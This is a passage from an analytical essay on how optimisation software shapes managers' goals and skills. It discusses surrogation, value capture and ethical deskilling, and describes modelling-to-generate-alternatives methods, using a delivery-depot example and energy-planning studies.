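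Figures from four app marketplaces are similarly ambiguous. The number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't, and a larger share of them failed to find a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or whether users hadn't discovered them yet. If they were poor, AI had made it easier to build apps without making developers better at deciding which ones were worth building.

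A company could test its reviewers' judgement more directly by slipping changes with known faults into the queue, with safeguards to stop them reaching customers. Some faults should be ones automated tests can't catch, such as a feature that works but contradicts what the customer asked for. Repeating the exercise as output grew would show which faults reviewers stopped noticing first.

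## How long use changes goals and skills

A depot manager who skips the phone calls because 60 plans came in this morning can make them again on a quieter day. After five years with the software, the same manager may no longer think of making them. The manager may now want plans to achieve something different, or may have lost the ability to judge a plan without the figures. The evidence on changed goals comes mostly from short experiments and from philosophy. A few studies have measured lost skill directly, but none measured ethical judgement.

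### Surrogation

Surrogation means treating a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. Suppose the delivery firm wants satisfied customers and counts late deliveries to track satisfaction. A manager who surrogates sees that only three deliveries were late and concludes that the customers are satisfied, although drivers in a hurry have been leaving parcels in the rain. Surrogation goes further than quantification fixation, in which people give a number too much weight but still know that other things matter.

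Much of the research comes from accounting, because firms often turn a strategy into measures and then pay managers based on them. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) based their predictions on attribute substitution, the habit of answering an easy question in place of a hard one, such as whether the survey score went up instead of whether customers are delighted. They predicted that managers would surrogate most when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy, and less when it depended on several. Two experiments supported both predictions.

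A firm could copy this cheaply by adding complaints and repeat orders to its count of late deliveries. It's less clear why this would work. Seeing three imperfect measures of satisfaction might remind the manager that none of them is the same as satisfaction. But three measures also cover more of the goal than one, so even a manager who thought only about the bonus would probably treat customers better.

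In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) later tested how pay affects surrogation. Eighty online workers imagined that they managed a city's water treatment plant and had to cut its costs. They chose among nine ways of treating the water, all within the acceptable range for quality but with possible drawbacks. They read that poorer water could seriously affect people who were very old, very young or ill. Half received a fixed $5 on top of a basic fee, and the other half received a share of the plant's savings.

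Akinyele measured surrogation by the number of the option each participant chose, from 1 to 9. The average was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with a share of the savings, a gap of about one standard deviation. Participants also read either that the city council pursued savings regardless of its consultant's warnings or that it took the warnings into account. This made no clear difference, with average choices of 6.03 when the council pursued savings regardless and 5.58 when it considered the warnings.

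The effect of pay is large, but it may not be surrogation. A participant who understood that savings and safe water are different things still earned more by choosing the cheaper treatment, and the choice did not affect anyone's actual drinking water.

Experiments without a bonus avoid this problem. *Surrogation*, a paper on measurement and mental effort, reports that the mere presence of a measure led managers to surrogate, or treat the measure as the goal, even when no pay depended on it. It also reports support for the theory that surrogating takes less effort than keeping the two apart. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found less surrogation where people showed more brain activity in scans and took longer to respond. This correlation doesn't prove that thinking harder prevents surrogation. If thinking harder does prevent it,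 a manager with a minute per plan should be more prone to surrogation than one with fifteen.

### Choosing the strategy and changing the measures

Managers seem to surrogate less when they have chosen the strategy themselves. Choi, Hecht and Tayler found this effect in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), but to their surprise they found no such reduction from deliberating about the strategy. If this holds outside the laboratory, a firm that invites its depot managers to a strategy workshop and then decides without them may gain little. Most depot managers have even less influence over the software's formula than they would have in such a workshop.

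Another remedy is to let managers revise the measures. Wang, Cheng and Chang (2023), in *Reducing Strategy Surrogation*, gave some participants a flexible measurement system and others a fixed one, and varied how fast the business environment changed. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment changed faster and money invested in one project was not available for another.

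UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* gives the example of a carmaker that measures innovation by counting new features in each model. If customers start to care more about after-sales service, a manager with a flexible system can add a measure of that. The researchers think this flexibility works because it prompts managers to ask whether a measure still fits, which reminds them that it is only a measure. If so, flexibility would help even a manager who changed nothing. However, a manager who can change the measures can also choose flattering ones, so a firm that bases pay on them may not want to allow this.

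Experiments of this kind show how readily people confuse a measure with a goal, but not whether years of use make the confusion worse. Experience could instead reduce it, since a depot manager who has taken a hundred calls about wet parcels may know better than anyone what the late-delivery count leaves out.

### Value capture

A manager who surrogates still wants satisfied customers, but C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, writes about people whose values change. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long holiday in Europe with two friends, John and Shelley, who both wore Fitbits to count their steps. The two friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target.

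Nguyen defines value capture in three stages. A person has rich and subtle values, then enters a social environment that offers simplified, usually numerical versions of them, and the simplified versions come to dominate the person's reasoning about what to do. Nguyen's examples include citation rates, school rankings, grade averages and likes on social media. Nguyen is most interested in cases where an institution presents a metric and people internalise it.

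According to this account, people are vulnerable because clear numbers have an advantage both when they think privately and when they justify decisions to others. A manager who tells a meeting that plan B saves ten kilometres will probably face less debate than one who says that plan D seems fairer. After enough meetings, the manager might find it easier to care about distance than about fairness.

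According to Nguyen, people normally keep adjusting their values, and exactly how they express them, in the light of experience. The harm comes when they adopt an institution's metric and so leave that work to someone else. Nguyen compares this to buying values "off the rack" when they should be tailored to a particular person or community. A manager at a rural depot might learn from the drivers that fairness there depends less on heavy parcels than on who gets home before dark. A company-wide fairness score based on parcel weight wouldn't reflect that, and a manager who had adopted the score as a personal standard would have stopped asking the drivers what was fair.

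The definition of value capture has shifted over time. The Inexact Sciences' *Surrogation*, an essay that compares several related ideas, gives a version from Nguyen's 2020 book with a fourth stage, in which our lives get worse. The 2024 paper omits that stage, so its definition leaves open whether value capture is harmful. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview in which Nguyen, discussing a newer book, *The Score*, also includes people whose values are still developing, and technologies as well as institutions. This broader version would cover a trainee who learns to plan routes from the software and never forms a view of fairness for the numbers to replace.

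### How value capture differs from surrogation

Suppose three managers all choose plan B, which sends the newest driver to every tower block. A colleague then points this out.

| | What the manager wants | How the manager responds |
|---|---|---|
| Following an incentive | The bonus | Knew already and keeps plan B |
| Surrogation | A good plan, which the manager assumes is the one with the best figures | Sees the mistake and may switch to plan D |
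| Value capture | The best figures | Sees no mistake and keeps plan B |

The test for distortion detects surrogation, because the manager's own goal hasn't changed, but it misses value capture, in which the goal does change.

Surrogation is harder to distinguish from a response to incentives in real cases. UNSW BusinessThink attributes the scandal at Wells Fargo to surrogation. The American bank judged its cross-selling strategy by the number of accounts per customer and ended up with 3.5 million unauthorised ones. But employees who opened accounts without permission can hardly have believed they were serving those customers. They were more likely following an incentive, or afraid of missing a target. Surrogation may better describe executives who saw the count rise and thought the strategy was working. The bank has since adopted several customer-focused measures, according to NC State's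 *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*. These could help with either problem.

### Objections to the account

A simple metric can improve someone's life. A desk worker who starts counting steps may come to care about the count and be healthier for it. Nguyen allows for some of this by excluding from value capture cases where people keep full reflective control of a metric, choosing it, monitoring it and adapting it in light of their richer values. But it's hard to tell from outside whether someone controls a metric or has been captured by it. Nguyen only guesses that John and Shelley never consciously decided to put steps first, and they might have said that two weeks of opera and long dinners was exactly when they needed the target.

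It is also unclear whether numbers deserve special blame. The Inexact Sciences argues that putting reality into words already simplifies it, and people often take over slogans from parents, professions and employers. This seems right, but a slogan leaves more for the person who adopts it to decide. A manager who has absorbed "treat drivers fairly" still has to work out each morning what that requires, whereas a target of the lowest total distance needs no interpretation.

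Shared metrics also have a public purpose. A large firm can't compare its depots if each manager defines success differently, and a manager's personal values may include favouring old friends. Even a crude count of heavy stops per driver would let the newest driver prove a complaint of favouritism. Value capture is therefore a greater loss when the manager's original values were good, and Nguyen's description of tailored values can make such cases seem more common than they may be.

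Some management writers think the discussion places too little blame on leaders. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* compares blaming metrics to blaming speedometers for drunk driving. Leaders choose the measures and the bonuses, and the water-plant experiment suggests that bonuses matter a great deal. But if a measure can cause surrogation even when pay doesn't depend on it, a well-meaning firm can cause some just by displaying the measure.

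Nguyen argues from examples and does not track anyone's values over time. The holiday story makes value capture easy to recognise, but we can't infer from it how many depot managers would experience value capture or how long it would take.

### The argument that tools erode ethical skill

Even a manager who still cares about fairness needs skill to see what it requires in a particular case. Bellenguez and colleagues call this skill practical wisdom, after Aristotle. People acquire it by handling the same kind of problem many times, hearing from those affected and trying different responses. An experienced planner knows the exceptions and borderline cases but often can't state them as rules, so the analyst can't transfer all of this knowledge to the software.

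Bellenguez and colleagues argue that the software causes what they call ethical deskilling, by reducing the practice on which managers' knowledge depends. A ready-made recommendation lets a manager decide without asking many questions, and fixed screens can make it hard to enter an exception even when the manager wants one. Experienced managers gradually lose the ability to analyse a decision in detail, and new managers never develop it.

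The loss may also affect whether anyone repairs the software. Managers in a company where every depot plans with the same tool come to see the work mainly through the categories the analyst chose. If customers start ordering sacks of cat litter instead of paperbacks, the drivers' work gets much heavier while distances and late deliveries stay the same. A manager who helps to load the vans would notice, but one who looks only at the screen might not. Bellenguez and colleagues add that even when managers detect such changes, they seldom discuss them much, so the model is revised too rarely.

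They argue for this without measuring it, and describe the loss of ethical sensitivity as something one can postulate. Some of the court and welfare evidence suggests the opposite. Virginia's judges relied less on risk scores over time, and staff at the child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they used the tool in their daily work. The judges and staff still heard from defendants, lawyers and callers. Ethical deskilling seems more likely where the tool has replaced such contact, for instance if the manager no longer speaks to the drivers.

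### Measurements of professional skill

Measuring skill loss requires taking the tool away. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it in some examinations but not others.

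The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant and remained so after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

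The study was observational, and something besides the doctors' skill may have changed. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it arrived. Since this kind of software usually raises detection, the drop suggests the patients or the working conditions were different too.

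If the software did cause the drop, the doctors may have lost some ability to spot adenomas, or they may have grown used to waiting for a marker on the screen and looked less carefully without one. A change of habit might reverse within days, while regaining lost ability would take retraining. Three months of data is not enough to tell the two apart.

Research on pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that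 an instrument had failed. The study was small and had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill each of them had lost.

The pilots' pattern is more worrying for the depot, where the work is nearly all thinking. But both studies concern tasks with a right answer. A laboratory can confirm whether a growth is an adenoma, and a simulator records where the aircraft is. There is no comparable way to check whether a manager has correctly judged what is fair to the newest driver, which helps explain why ethical deskilling remains an argument rather than an empirical finding.

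### Designers who fear losing their skills

Interviews can at least show whether people notice such changes in themselves. For *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026) held workshops in 2025 with 15 professionals who design digital products or research how people use them, and interviewed 14 of them afterwards. The participants worked in the United States, Canada and South Korea, and used AI to transcribe interviews, draft documents and produce designs.

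The designers used AI mainly for efficiency, and one said that it had made them ten times better. But a product designer who had automated much of the job said, "I feel like I'm losing my core skills", and worried about looking replaceable. An intern wondered which "muscles" designers were no longer using. Senior designers were especially concerned that junior colleagues might finish tasks without learning to evaluate the results.

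Another worry was about the team, not individual ability. A senior designer at a finance company said that colleagues had begun to accept AI output as an easy answer because it seemed "less political" than anyone's own proposal. They argued less, though the designer thought most of the conflicts had been productive. Although ending a pointless argument is a benefit, people often raise unmeasured goals by disagreeing with a colleague in a meeting, so a team that stops disagreeing may stop hearing about them.

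Managers and designers differed over what counted as success. Managers tended to look for productivity and savings, while some designers cared more about craft, rigour and having a say in which tools they used. One manager described having to push team members who objected to AI on ethical grounds. Several participants also said checking the output and prompting the software again took a lot of time, which was often left out of efficiency assessments.

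These reports come from a small group, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, and some of the discussion concerned hypothetical workplaces. Cha and colleagues did not test anyone's design skills, so the participants may have lost less skill than they feared, or more than they noticed. Most of the tools generated text and images rather than optimising a formula, but the participants still described a way that surrogation could arise. People often judged whether AI was helping by counting sign-ups and downloads, which show that employees have the software but not whether their work is any better.

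## Tool designs that keep unmeasured goals in view

The depot manager can't choose plan D if the software never shows it, and after five years may no longer think to ask for it. Analysts can reduce this problem by changing what the software searches for, what the screen shows or when the manager sees the scores. The most developed method is modelling to generate alternatives (MGA), which searches for plans that are nearly optimal but differ from one another. Planners have used it for land, water and farming, and increasingly for energy systems.

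### How MGA works

MGA depends on slack, which is how much worse than the optimum a plan may be on the measured goal. The search has four steps:

1. The software finds the best possible value of the objective function, called f*.
2. Someone chooses the slack s, such as 0.1 for 10%.
3. Among all plans within the slack, the software looks for the one that differs most from the plans it has already found.
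4. The software adds that plan to the list and returns to step 3 until the list is long enough.

When f is a cost, a plan *x* is within the slack if

f(*x*) ≤ (1 + s)f*.

The analyst also has to define "different". An early method called Hop, Skip and Jump comes from Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, who tried it on a land-use plan for a regional planning commission. *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)* (2019) gives its version of step 3 as

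minimise p = Σ xₖ, added up over every k in K,

where K contains the choices that earlier plans used. If the cheapest energy system relies on wind and gas, the next search uses as little of both as the slack permits, and has to meet demand in some other way. In later rounds, a choice counts for more if several earlier plans used it.

At the depot, a choice could be assigning one stop to one driver. This example has 300 stops and uses the same formula as before to score the four plans, counting a late delivery as ten kilometres. The overlaps in the last two columns are invented.

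| Plan | Score | Above the optimum | Stops with the same driver as in B | Stops with the same driver as in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 520 | 6.1% | 275 | 200 |
| B | 490 | 0% | 300 | 190 |
| C | 500 | 2.0% | 260 | 180 |
| D | 520 | 6.1% | 190 | 300 |

Plan B has the best score, so f* is 490. With a slack of 10%, any plan that scores up to 539 qualifies, and all four do. D has the least in common with B, so the software adds it to the list. It then adds up each remaining plan's overlap with B and D, and picks C because its total is lower (440, against 475 for A). The manager can now compare B, D and C, and may notice that D divides the tower blocks among six drivers. The software doesn't measure fairness, and added D only because dividing the blocks this way changes a lot of assignments.

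With a slack of 5%, the limit would be 514.5 and D would not qualify. How the analyst defines the difference between plans matters just as much. If the analyst had compared them by the vans' departure times, the software might have returned three plans that all send the newest driver to the tower blocks.

### Why look at plans that score worse?

Searching below the optimum makes sense only if the formula is incomplete. Plan D illustrates Brill's point that leaving something out of the formula can put the best plan off the Pareto front. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, Brill also argued that people's preferences can be irregular, so that several quite different plans are each better than any plan similar to them. Small adjustments to the optimum then won't lead to the best plan, and the planner has to consider plans that differ more from it.

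*Modeling to Generate Alternatives* points out that models often have many solutions that score almost the same but involve drastically different decisions. Some of these may be much better on issues outside the model, which may be qualitative, unmentioned by the decision-makers, or not yet known to anyone. Choosing one of these solutions over the top-scoring one therefore lowers the score by a small amount that is known in advance, while the possible gain is unknown.

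Generating alternatives may also bring no gain on an unmeasured goal. *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives* (2025) applied MGA to a test model of a power grid, where the decision is which lines to switch on or off, and then scored the results on goals the search had ignored. Most of the alternatives beat the cheapest configuration on one of these goals. But few or none did better at keeping the grid close to its usual layout, or at letting operators carry out the switching in a workable order. The search favoured variety in the switching, which tends to conflict with staying close to the usual layout.

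The depot could have the same problem. If the drivers mainly want to keep the streets they know, a search for unusual assignments is a poor way to help them. Families in Boston who objected to sudden changes in school hours would probably also have gained little from a list of radically different timetables. A limit on change, like the one Michelle Wu proposed, would have helped them more.

### A few different plans or many similar ones

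Li and Zhu (2024), in *Balancing Optimality and Diversity*, worked out how software should choose a short list for someone who cares about more than the formula includes. They split the true value of a plan into two parts,

true value = Y + U,

where Y is the part that the measured characteristics predict and U is everything else. If every plan on the list has a similar Y, the person gains by finding one with a high U.

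A simple case of their model shows why variety matters. Suppose U has a standard deviation of σ, and any two plans on the list have a correlation of r between their values of U. The best of m plans then exceeds the average by an expected

σ√(1 − r) × eₘ,

where eₘ is the same expected maximum as in the depot model. Ten unrelated plans give a gain of 1.54σ. If the plans are so similar that r is 0.9, ten of them give only 0.49σ and a hundred give 0.79σ. Three unrelated plans give 0.85σ, so the manager would do better with those three than with a hundred variations on plan B.

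Longer lists also bring diminishing returns. Li and Zhu proved that the gain grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the list's length. A list of a hundred unrelated plans takes ten times as much reading as a list of ten, but adds less than 1σ to the gain.

It is hard to know which plans are related. Two sets of routes can look very different on a map and still be equally hard on the newest driver. Li and Zhu's method starts with an assumption about how the missing considerations vary from plan to plan, and can revise it as people compare options. They tested the method in simulations and then used it to group 78 small areas of Atlanta into six police zones. One of the resulting plans resembled the one the police department had adopted. The resemblance is encouraging, but Li and Zhu had no data on what the police wanted. Their theory also assumes that people pick the truly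 best plan on the list, which the experiments on quantification fixation give some reason to doubt.

Evidence from people goes back to *MGA* (Brill, Flach and colleagues, 1990), which describes an interactive system built around an airline-scheduling problem. The experimental evidence supported the view that people and software together perform better when the person sees a few different alternatives than when the options are all similar. This counts against the common practice of making small changes to a model's inputs and running it again, which often produces similar options. The result doesn't establish that people with an MGA list decide better than people without software, because it only compares varied lists with similar ones.

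### The sliders in Longyearbyen

Researchers have rarely shown MGA results to the people who would live with the decision. Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, did so in Longyearbyen, a Norwegian Arctic settlement that has shut its coal plant and now burns diesel. It is too remote for a cable to the mainland, so it must produce or store all its power and heat locally, or import the fuel.

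The researchers first computed 56,050 workable energy systems, costing up to 125% more than the cheapest. In March 2024 they approached residents in public places such as the grocery store and the university centre, and 126 people, about 5% of the population, completed the exercise. Each person used five sliders to set investment in wind power, solar power, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. Whenever one slider moved, the software recalculated the limits on the others, so nobody could design a system that failed to supply the town. The screen also showed how the design performed on seven measures, including extra cost, electricity price, emissions and vulnerability to disruption.

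A line on each slider marked the cheapest design, but the sliders started elsewhere, at an arbitrary position that the researchers used for everyone.

The systems participants submitted cost an average of 81% more than the cheapest design (median 91%). When the researchers then asked how much extra cost they would accept to serve their priorities better, participants said 26% on average (median 15%).

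One reading is that people could see the optimum but chose something else because they cared about other things. Emissions were a priority for 69% of them and vulnerability for 49%, compared with 25% for system cost. Except for heat price, people who said a goal mattered to them generally chose designs that did better on it, so they weren't moving the sliders at random.

Alternatively, people may not have grasped the cost. Nearly half listed the electricity price as a priority, yet many still submitted systems far more expensive than the optimum. Most sessions lasted between 5 and 20 minutes, and as far as the researchers know, nobody read the information sheet. A percentage on top of total system cost is also much harder to picture than a monthly bill. Participants may even have spent more than their own goals required, since fairly cheap designs could already balance low emissions against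 vulnerability.

Two other explanations make both readings less certain. The Norwegian government heavily subsidises Longyearbyen, so residents may have assumed that somebody else would pay, in which case they could consistently want an expensive system and refuse to pay for it. The starting position may also have pulled people's choices towards it. Everyone started from the same position, so the study can't separate this effect from what people wanted.

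People's designs matched their priorities, so they were probably not just confused. But it would be a mistake to tell the town council that residents had accepted an 81% increase. Vågerö and colleagues suggest showing the cost as a household bill and varying the starting position. Also letting people revise their designs after seeing the bill would come close to testing whether the sliders had distorted anyone's judgement.

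The study provides only limited evidence about unmeasured goals, because even the goals that drew people away from the cheapest design were shown as numbers. The screen displayed cost alongside six other figures. The researchers chose the weights in the vulnerability score, giving half to imports and the rest to weather, heat storage and the complexity of the system. They measured visual impact only by the megawatts of wind power. Participants who wanted to bring back coal, build a nuclear plant or use less energy had no slider for these options and could only say so in a comment.

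### Letting people's objectives steer the search

In ordinary MGA, the analyst decides how the alternatives should differ. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) tried to give that decision to the people affected. They studied the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum, a German university that uses about as much energy as 12,000 households.

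They first interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff and a climate campaigner, about what the energy supply should achieve. They turned the answers into 11 measures, such as investment cost, land use and truck deliveries to the campus. For nearly all of these, they identified the technologies that raise the measure most and those that keep it low. The search then increased or reduced these groups of technologies as far as the slack allowed, at five levels of slack from 1% to 30%. This produced 691 designs, including the cheapest.

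Similarly, if a depot's drivers said that stairs were the worst part of the job, the analyst could have the software vary who gets the stops with stairs.

Steering the search this way helped somewhat. It produced a clearly wider range of results than a standard version that varied one technology at a time on four of the 11 measures: investment cost, staffing, technical difficulty and use of campus space. On most of the others, the standard version already covered almost the whole range.

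Bergup and colleagues then returned to 12 of the interviewees, two of whom answered jointly, which gave them 11 sets of preferences. They scored each design from 0 to 1 on every measure and combined the scores as

V = (Σ wⱼvⱼ^γ)^(1/γ),

where vⱼ is the score on measure j, wⱼ is the weight that the stakeholder gives it, and γ controls how far a good score on one measure can make up for a bad one on another. With γ = 1, this is an ordinary weighted average. Stakeholders mostly rejected what that implied, so the researchers used γ = 0.2. Take two equally weighted goals. A design that scores 0.5 on both and one that scores 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average, but with γ = 0.2 the totals are 0.50 and 0.34. A depot manager who thinks that no saving in distance can fully excuse a very unfair plan would probably want a low γ too.

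The cheapest of the 691 designs ranked between 50th and 200th, depending on the stakeholder. It was in the top tenth for only three of the 11 stakeholders, and no design was in the top tenth for everyone. But all the top-tenth designs ran a deep geothermal plant and used waste heat from the data centre at full capacity, so the stakeholders could agree on those parts of the system even though they ranked the designs differently.

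Even in 200th place, the cheapest design still beat about 70% of the alternatives, though many of those were deliberately extreme. Bergup and colleagues also calculated the rankings from the stakeholders' stated weights, without having them choose between finished designs. The result is another total score, which a busy committee could focus on just as the depot manager focuses on distance.

In *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024) had earlier proposed a method that doesn't require people to explain their choices. People look through an initial set of designs and pick their favourites. The software finds which technologies those favourites use unusually heavily or lightly, then searches for more designs with the same features. This could help someone who recognises a good plan but can't say what makes it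 good.

Lombardi and Pfenninger tested the method on a model of Portugal's energy system, using five invented preferences in place of real people's. These included low reliance on hydrogen and few wind farms concentrated in one region. For each one, they picked a design that satisfied it well, then gave the software the five designs but not the preferences. After the guided search, 18% of the designs scored within 25% of the best compromise between all five preferences, up from 1%. However, fewer designs satisfied the preference for little new infrastructure, because the method works largely by pushing some technologies to high levels.

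That is a reasonable test of whether the search can recover a hidden preference. It leaves out most of what makes real preferences difficult, since the invented stakeholders didn't change their minds or get tired of looking at designs. Bergup and colleagues worked with real people, but had to express each objective as a measure. Lombardi and Pfenninger's method can in principle respond to a goal that nobody has defined, if that goal affects which technologies people prefer. This version used only national totals, so it would have missed an objection to wind turbines on one hill.

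### Letting people question the results

People often discover what they want by reacting to a proposal, so another approach is to let them keep changing the request. Scott, Lesh and Klau argued in *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization* (2001) that people should help search for routes and schedules, because automatic methods optimise only an over-simplified description of the problem.

San Francisco's school timetable is the largest real example. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin describe an algorithm fast enough for officials to explore many timetables themselves, which made them less dependent on the researchers. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), officials could compare how thousands of near-optimal schedules affected transport costs, community preferences and existing routines.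 The district changed the hours of all 133 schools and saves more than $5 million a year. The tool was only part of the reason, because San Francisco started from an easier position than Boston.

A chatbot might eventually offer this kind of exploration to organisations that can't hire a research team. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) built AI agents that discuss a timetable for ten San Francisco schools and run an optimiser during the conversation. Other AI agents played principals, parents and officials, each with a hidden formula for what they wanted. Over nearly 3,500 conversations, these simulated stakeholders got the best possible timetable 65% of the time, compared with 17% when the agent had only one message to work from. Single messages did badly even when the stakeholder tried to include everything relevant.

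This is strong evidence against relying on one written request, at least for simulated clients. But Drossman and colleagues gave each client a fixed formula, so the experiment can't show whether talking to an optimiser changes what a person wants. They also found that general-purpose chatbots sometimes made modelling errors without warning. A depot manager who asked for fairer routes might get a plan that ignored the request, and might not notice.

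For some problems, people can add a new goal after the main search has finished. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives*, blend existing MGA designs by computing weighted averages, which takes seconds or less. In their example, an environmental group could ask how much farmland a power system could spare within the budget, while a climate group tried out limits on new gas plants. The blended designs are workable because the model is convex, meaning that any mixture of two workable designs is also workable. Parcel routes can't be blended this way, because half of plan B and half of plan D don't make a drivable set of routes.

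### Simpler changes to the screen

Firms can change how their existing delivery-planning software shows its results more easily than they can commission a new search method, which most won't do. Experiments support some of these display changes.

The best-supported change is to give every attribute the same format. In the promotion experiment by Chang and colleagues, people's choices shifted only when the formats were mixed. The depot could show the number of heavy stops per driver next to kilometres, or describe both in words, such as "about the usual distance" and "one driver gets all the tower blocks". Numbers preserve more detail, but they turn part of fairness into a measured goal. If the firm later attaches a bonus to the count of heavy stops, Goodhart's law applies to it too. Words avoid giving a ten-kilometre difference undue prominence, though they could hide a difference that matters.

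A manager can also record a judgement before seeing any scores, though the evidence that this helps is indirect. People who have already made an estimate usually give outside advice only modest weight, but that doesn't tell us how far they would have moved if they had seen the advice first. The concern about starting positions in Longyearbyen also supports recording a judgement first, since the first design a person sees may influence the last. A manager can't plan six rounds by hand every morning just to form a judgement, but could take two minutes to write down what the day's plan has to achieve, for example that the newest driver shouldn't get the tower blocks again, and then check the software's plans against that note.

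Having people form an opinion before they see the figures isn't always best. When the figures cover nearly everything that matters, as they do when a court decides whom to text about a hearing, an early opinion may only give people a position to defend.

The third change is to use scores to make a shortlist, then hide them while the manager chooses from it. The firm decides how much extra distance it will accept, and the software discards every plan over that limit. The manager has less need to see the remaining differences in distance because the firm has already agreed that they are acceptable. The shortlist has to include varied plans from across the permitted range, because the fairest plans in the depot model were rarely among the top scorers. Brill and colleagues' experiment supports including varied plans, but the case for hiding the scores is only inferred from the experiments on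 numbers. Without scores, a manager could easily pick a plan that costs 9% more for no good reason.

### Overload, lost time and missing goals

MGA can produce more alternatives than people can use. Bergup and colleagues report that stakeholders in an earlier project on the same Bochum campus found the large set of designs difficult to interpret. Summaries can also mislead people. Lau and colleagues warn that when analysts show the range of each measure, people may think they can have the best end of every range at once. At the depot, distances range from 400 to 470 km and late deliveries from 3 to 12, but no plan combines 400 km with three late deliveries. Interactive tools may not solve these problems. In a Swiss survey experiment cited by Vågerö and colleagues, they did not necessarily give people more insight than a few fixed scenarios.

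Some of the alternatives are also useless. When Bergup and colleagues set the optimiser to build as much of certain technologies as the budget allowed, some designs included equipment that would never run. In the depot example, the equivalent would be a plan that differs from B mainly because one van takes a pointless detour.

Comparing alternatives takes up time that the software was supposed to save. If each of the manager's 60 plans came with three alternatives, an hour would allow about 15 seconds for each option. MGA suits decisions that an organisation makes every few years, such as how to design a school timetable or a power system. A depot might use it every few months to explore different ways of organising the rounds. It could then agree on a rule, such as rotating the tower blocks, and add that rule to the daily software as a limit.

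Somebody also has to choose the slack, and there is no technical answer to how much a firm or a town should pay for goals it hasn't measured. Lombardi and Pfenninger allowed 10%, Bergup and colleagues up to 30%, and Vågerö and colleagues up to 125%. A low figure can exclude the fairest plan before anyone sees it, as 5% did with plan D, but raising it lets in more expensive plans, and somebody will have to pay the difference.

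Goals without a measure can still be overlooked. Several people in Bochum wanted a technically reliable energy supply, but the model didn't represent reliability, so reliability affected neither the search nor the ranking. Hop, Skip and Jump doesn't need a measure for every goal, but it can help with an unmeasured goal only if the search happens to produce a suitable plan and somebody recognises it. A manager who hasn't spoken to the drivers for years could compare plans B, C and D and notice only that D is ten kilometres longer than B.

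## Who is responsible for the distortion

Suppose the manager picks plan B because it is ten kilometres shorter than plan D. Plan B sends the newest driver to the tower blocks for the fourth week running, and the driver complains. The manager can say that the software ranked B first. The software company can say that the manager had the final choice, and the firm's directors can say that they never told anyone to treat a driver unfairly. All of this may be true, but the driver still has nobody to take the complaint to.

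Bellenguez and colleagues describe a responsible person as someone who has to answer for a decision by justifying it, amending it or bearing its consequences. They argue that software can't be responsible in this sense because it isn't autonomous or conscious and doesn't act voluntarily. But these three roles can fall to different people. The manager can justify today's choice, only the analyst can amend the formula, and the driver bears the consequences without having decided anything.

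### From one client to the general public

Bellenguez and colleagues argue that responsibility becomes harder to assign as a tool spreads. They begin with an analyst who builds a tool for a single client, such as the trader with one delivery round. The analyst understands decision problems in general, and so can foresee that a search for the shortest route will sacrifice considerations missing from the client's request. The analyst can also ask who else the route affects. But the analyst has to turn this thinking into rules before anyone uses the tool.

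By Arrow's theorem, no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. An analyst who designs a voting tool therefore has to choose which condition to give up, and has to make that choice on grounds other than mathematics.

The trader knows this round, including the exceptions that no rule anticipated, and can judge what to do on an unusual day. But a problem can go unaddressed when the trader and the analyst each believe the other is handling it. The analyst may assume that the trader will notice a tired driver, while the trader assumes that the software allows for breaks. They could sort out much of this by talking, but they can do less about the traffic and pollution that the round adds to, which are beyond the knowledge and power of one trader under pressure to make a profit.

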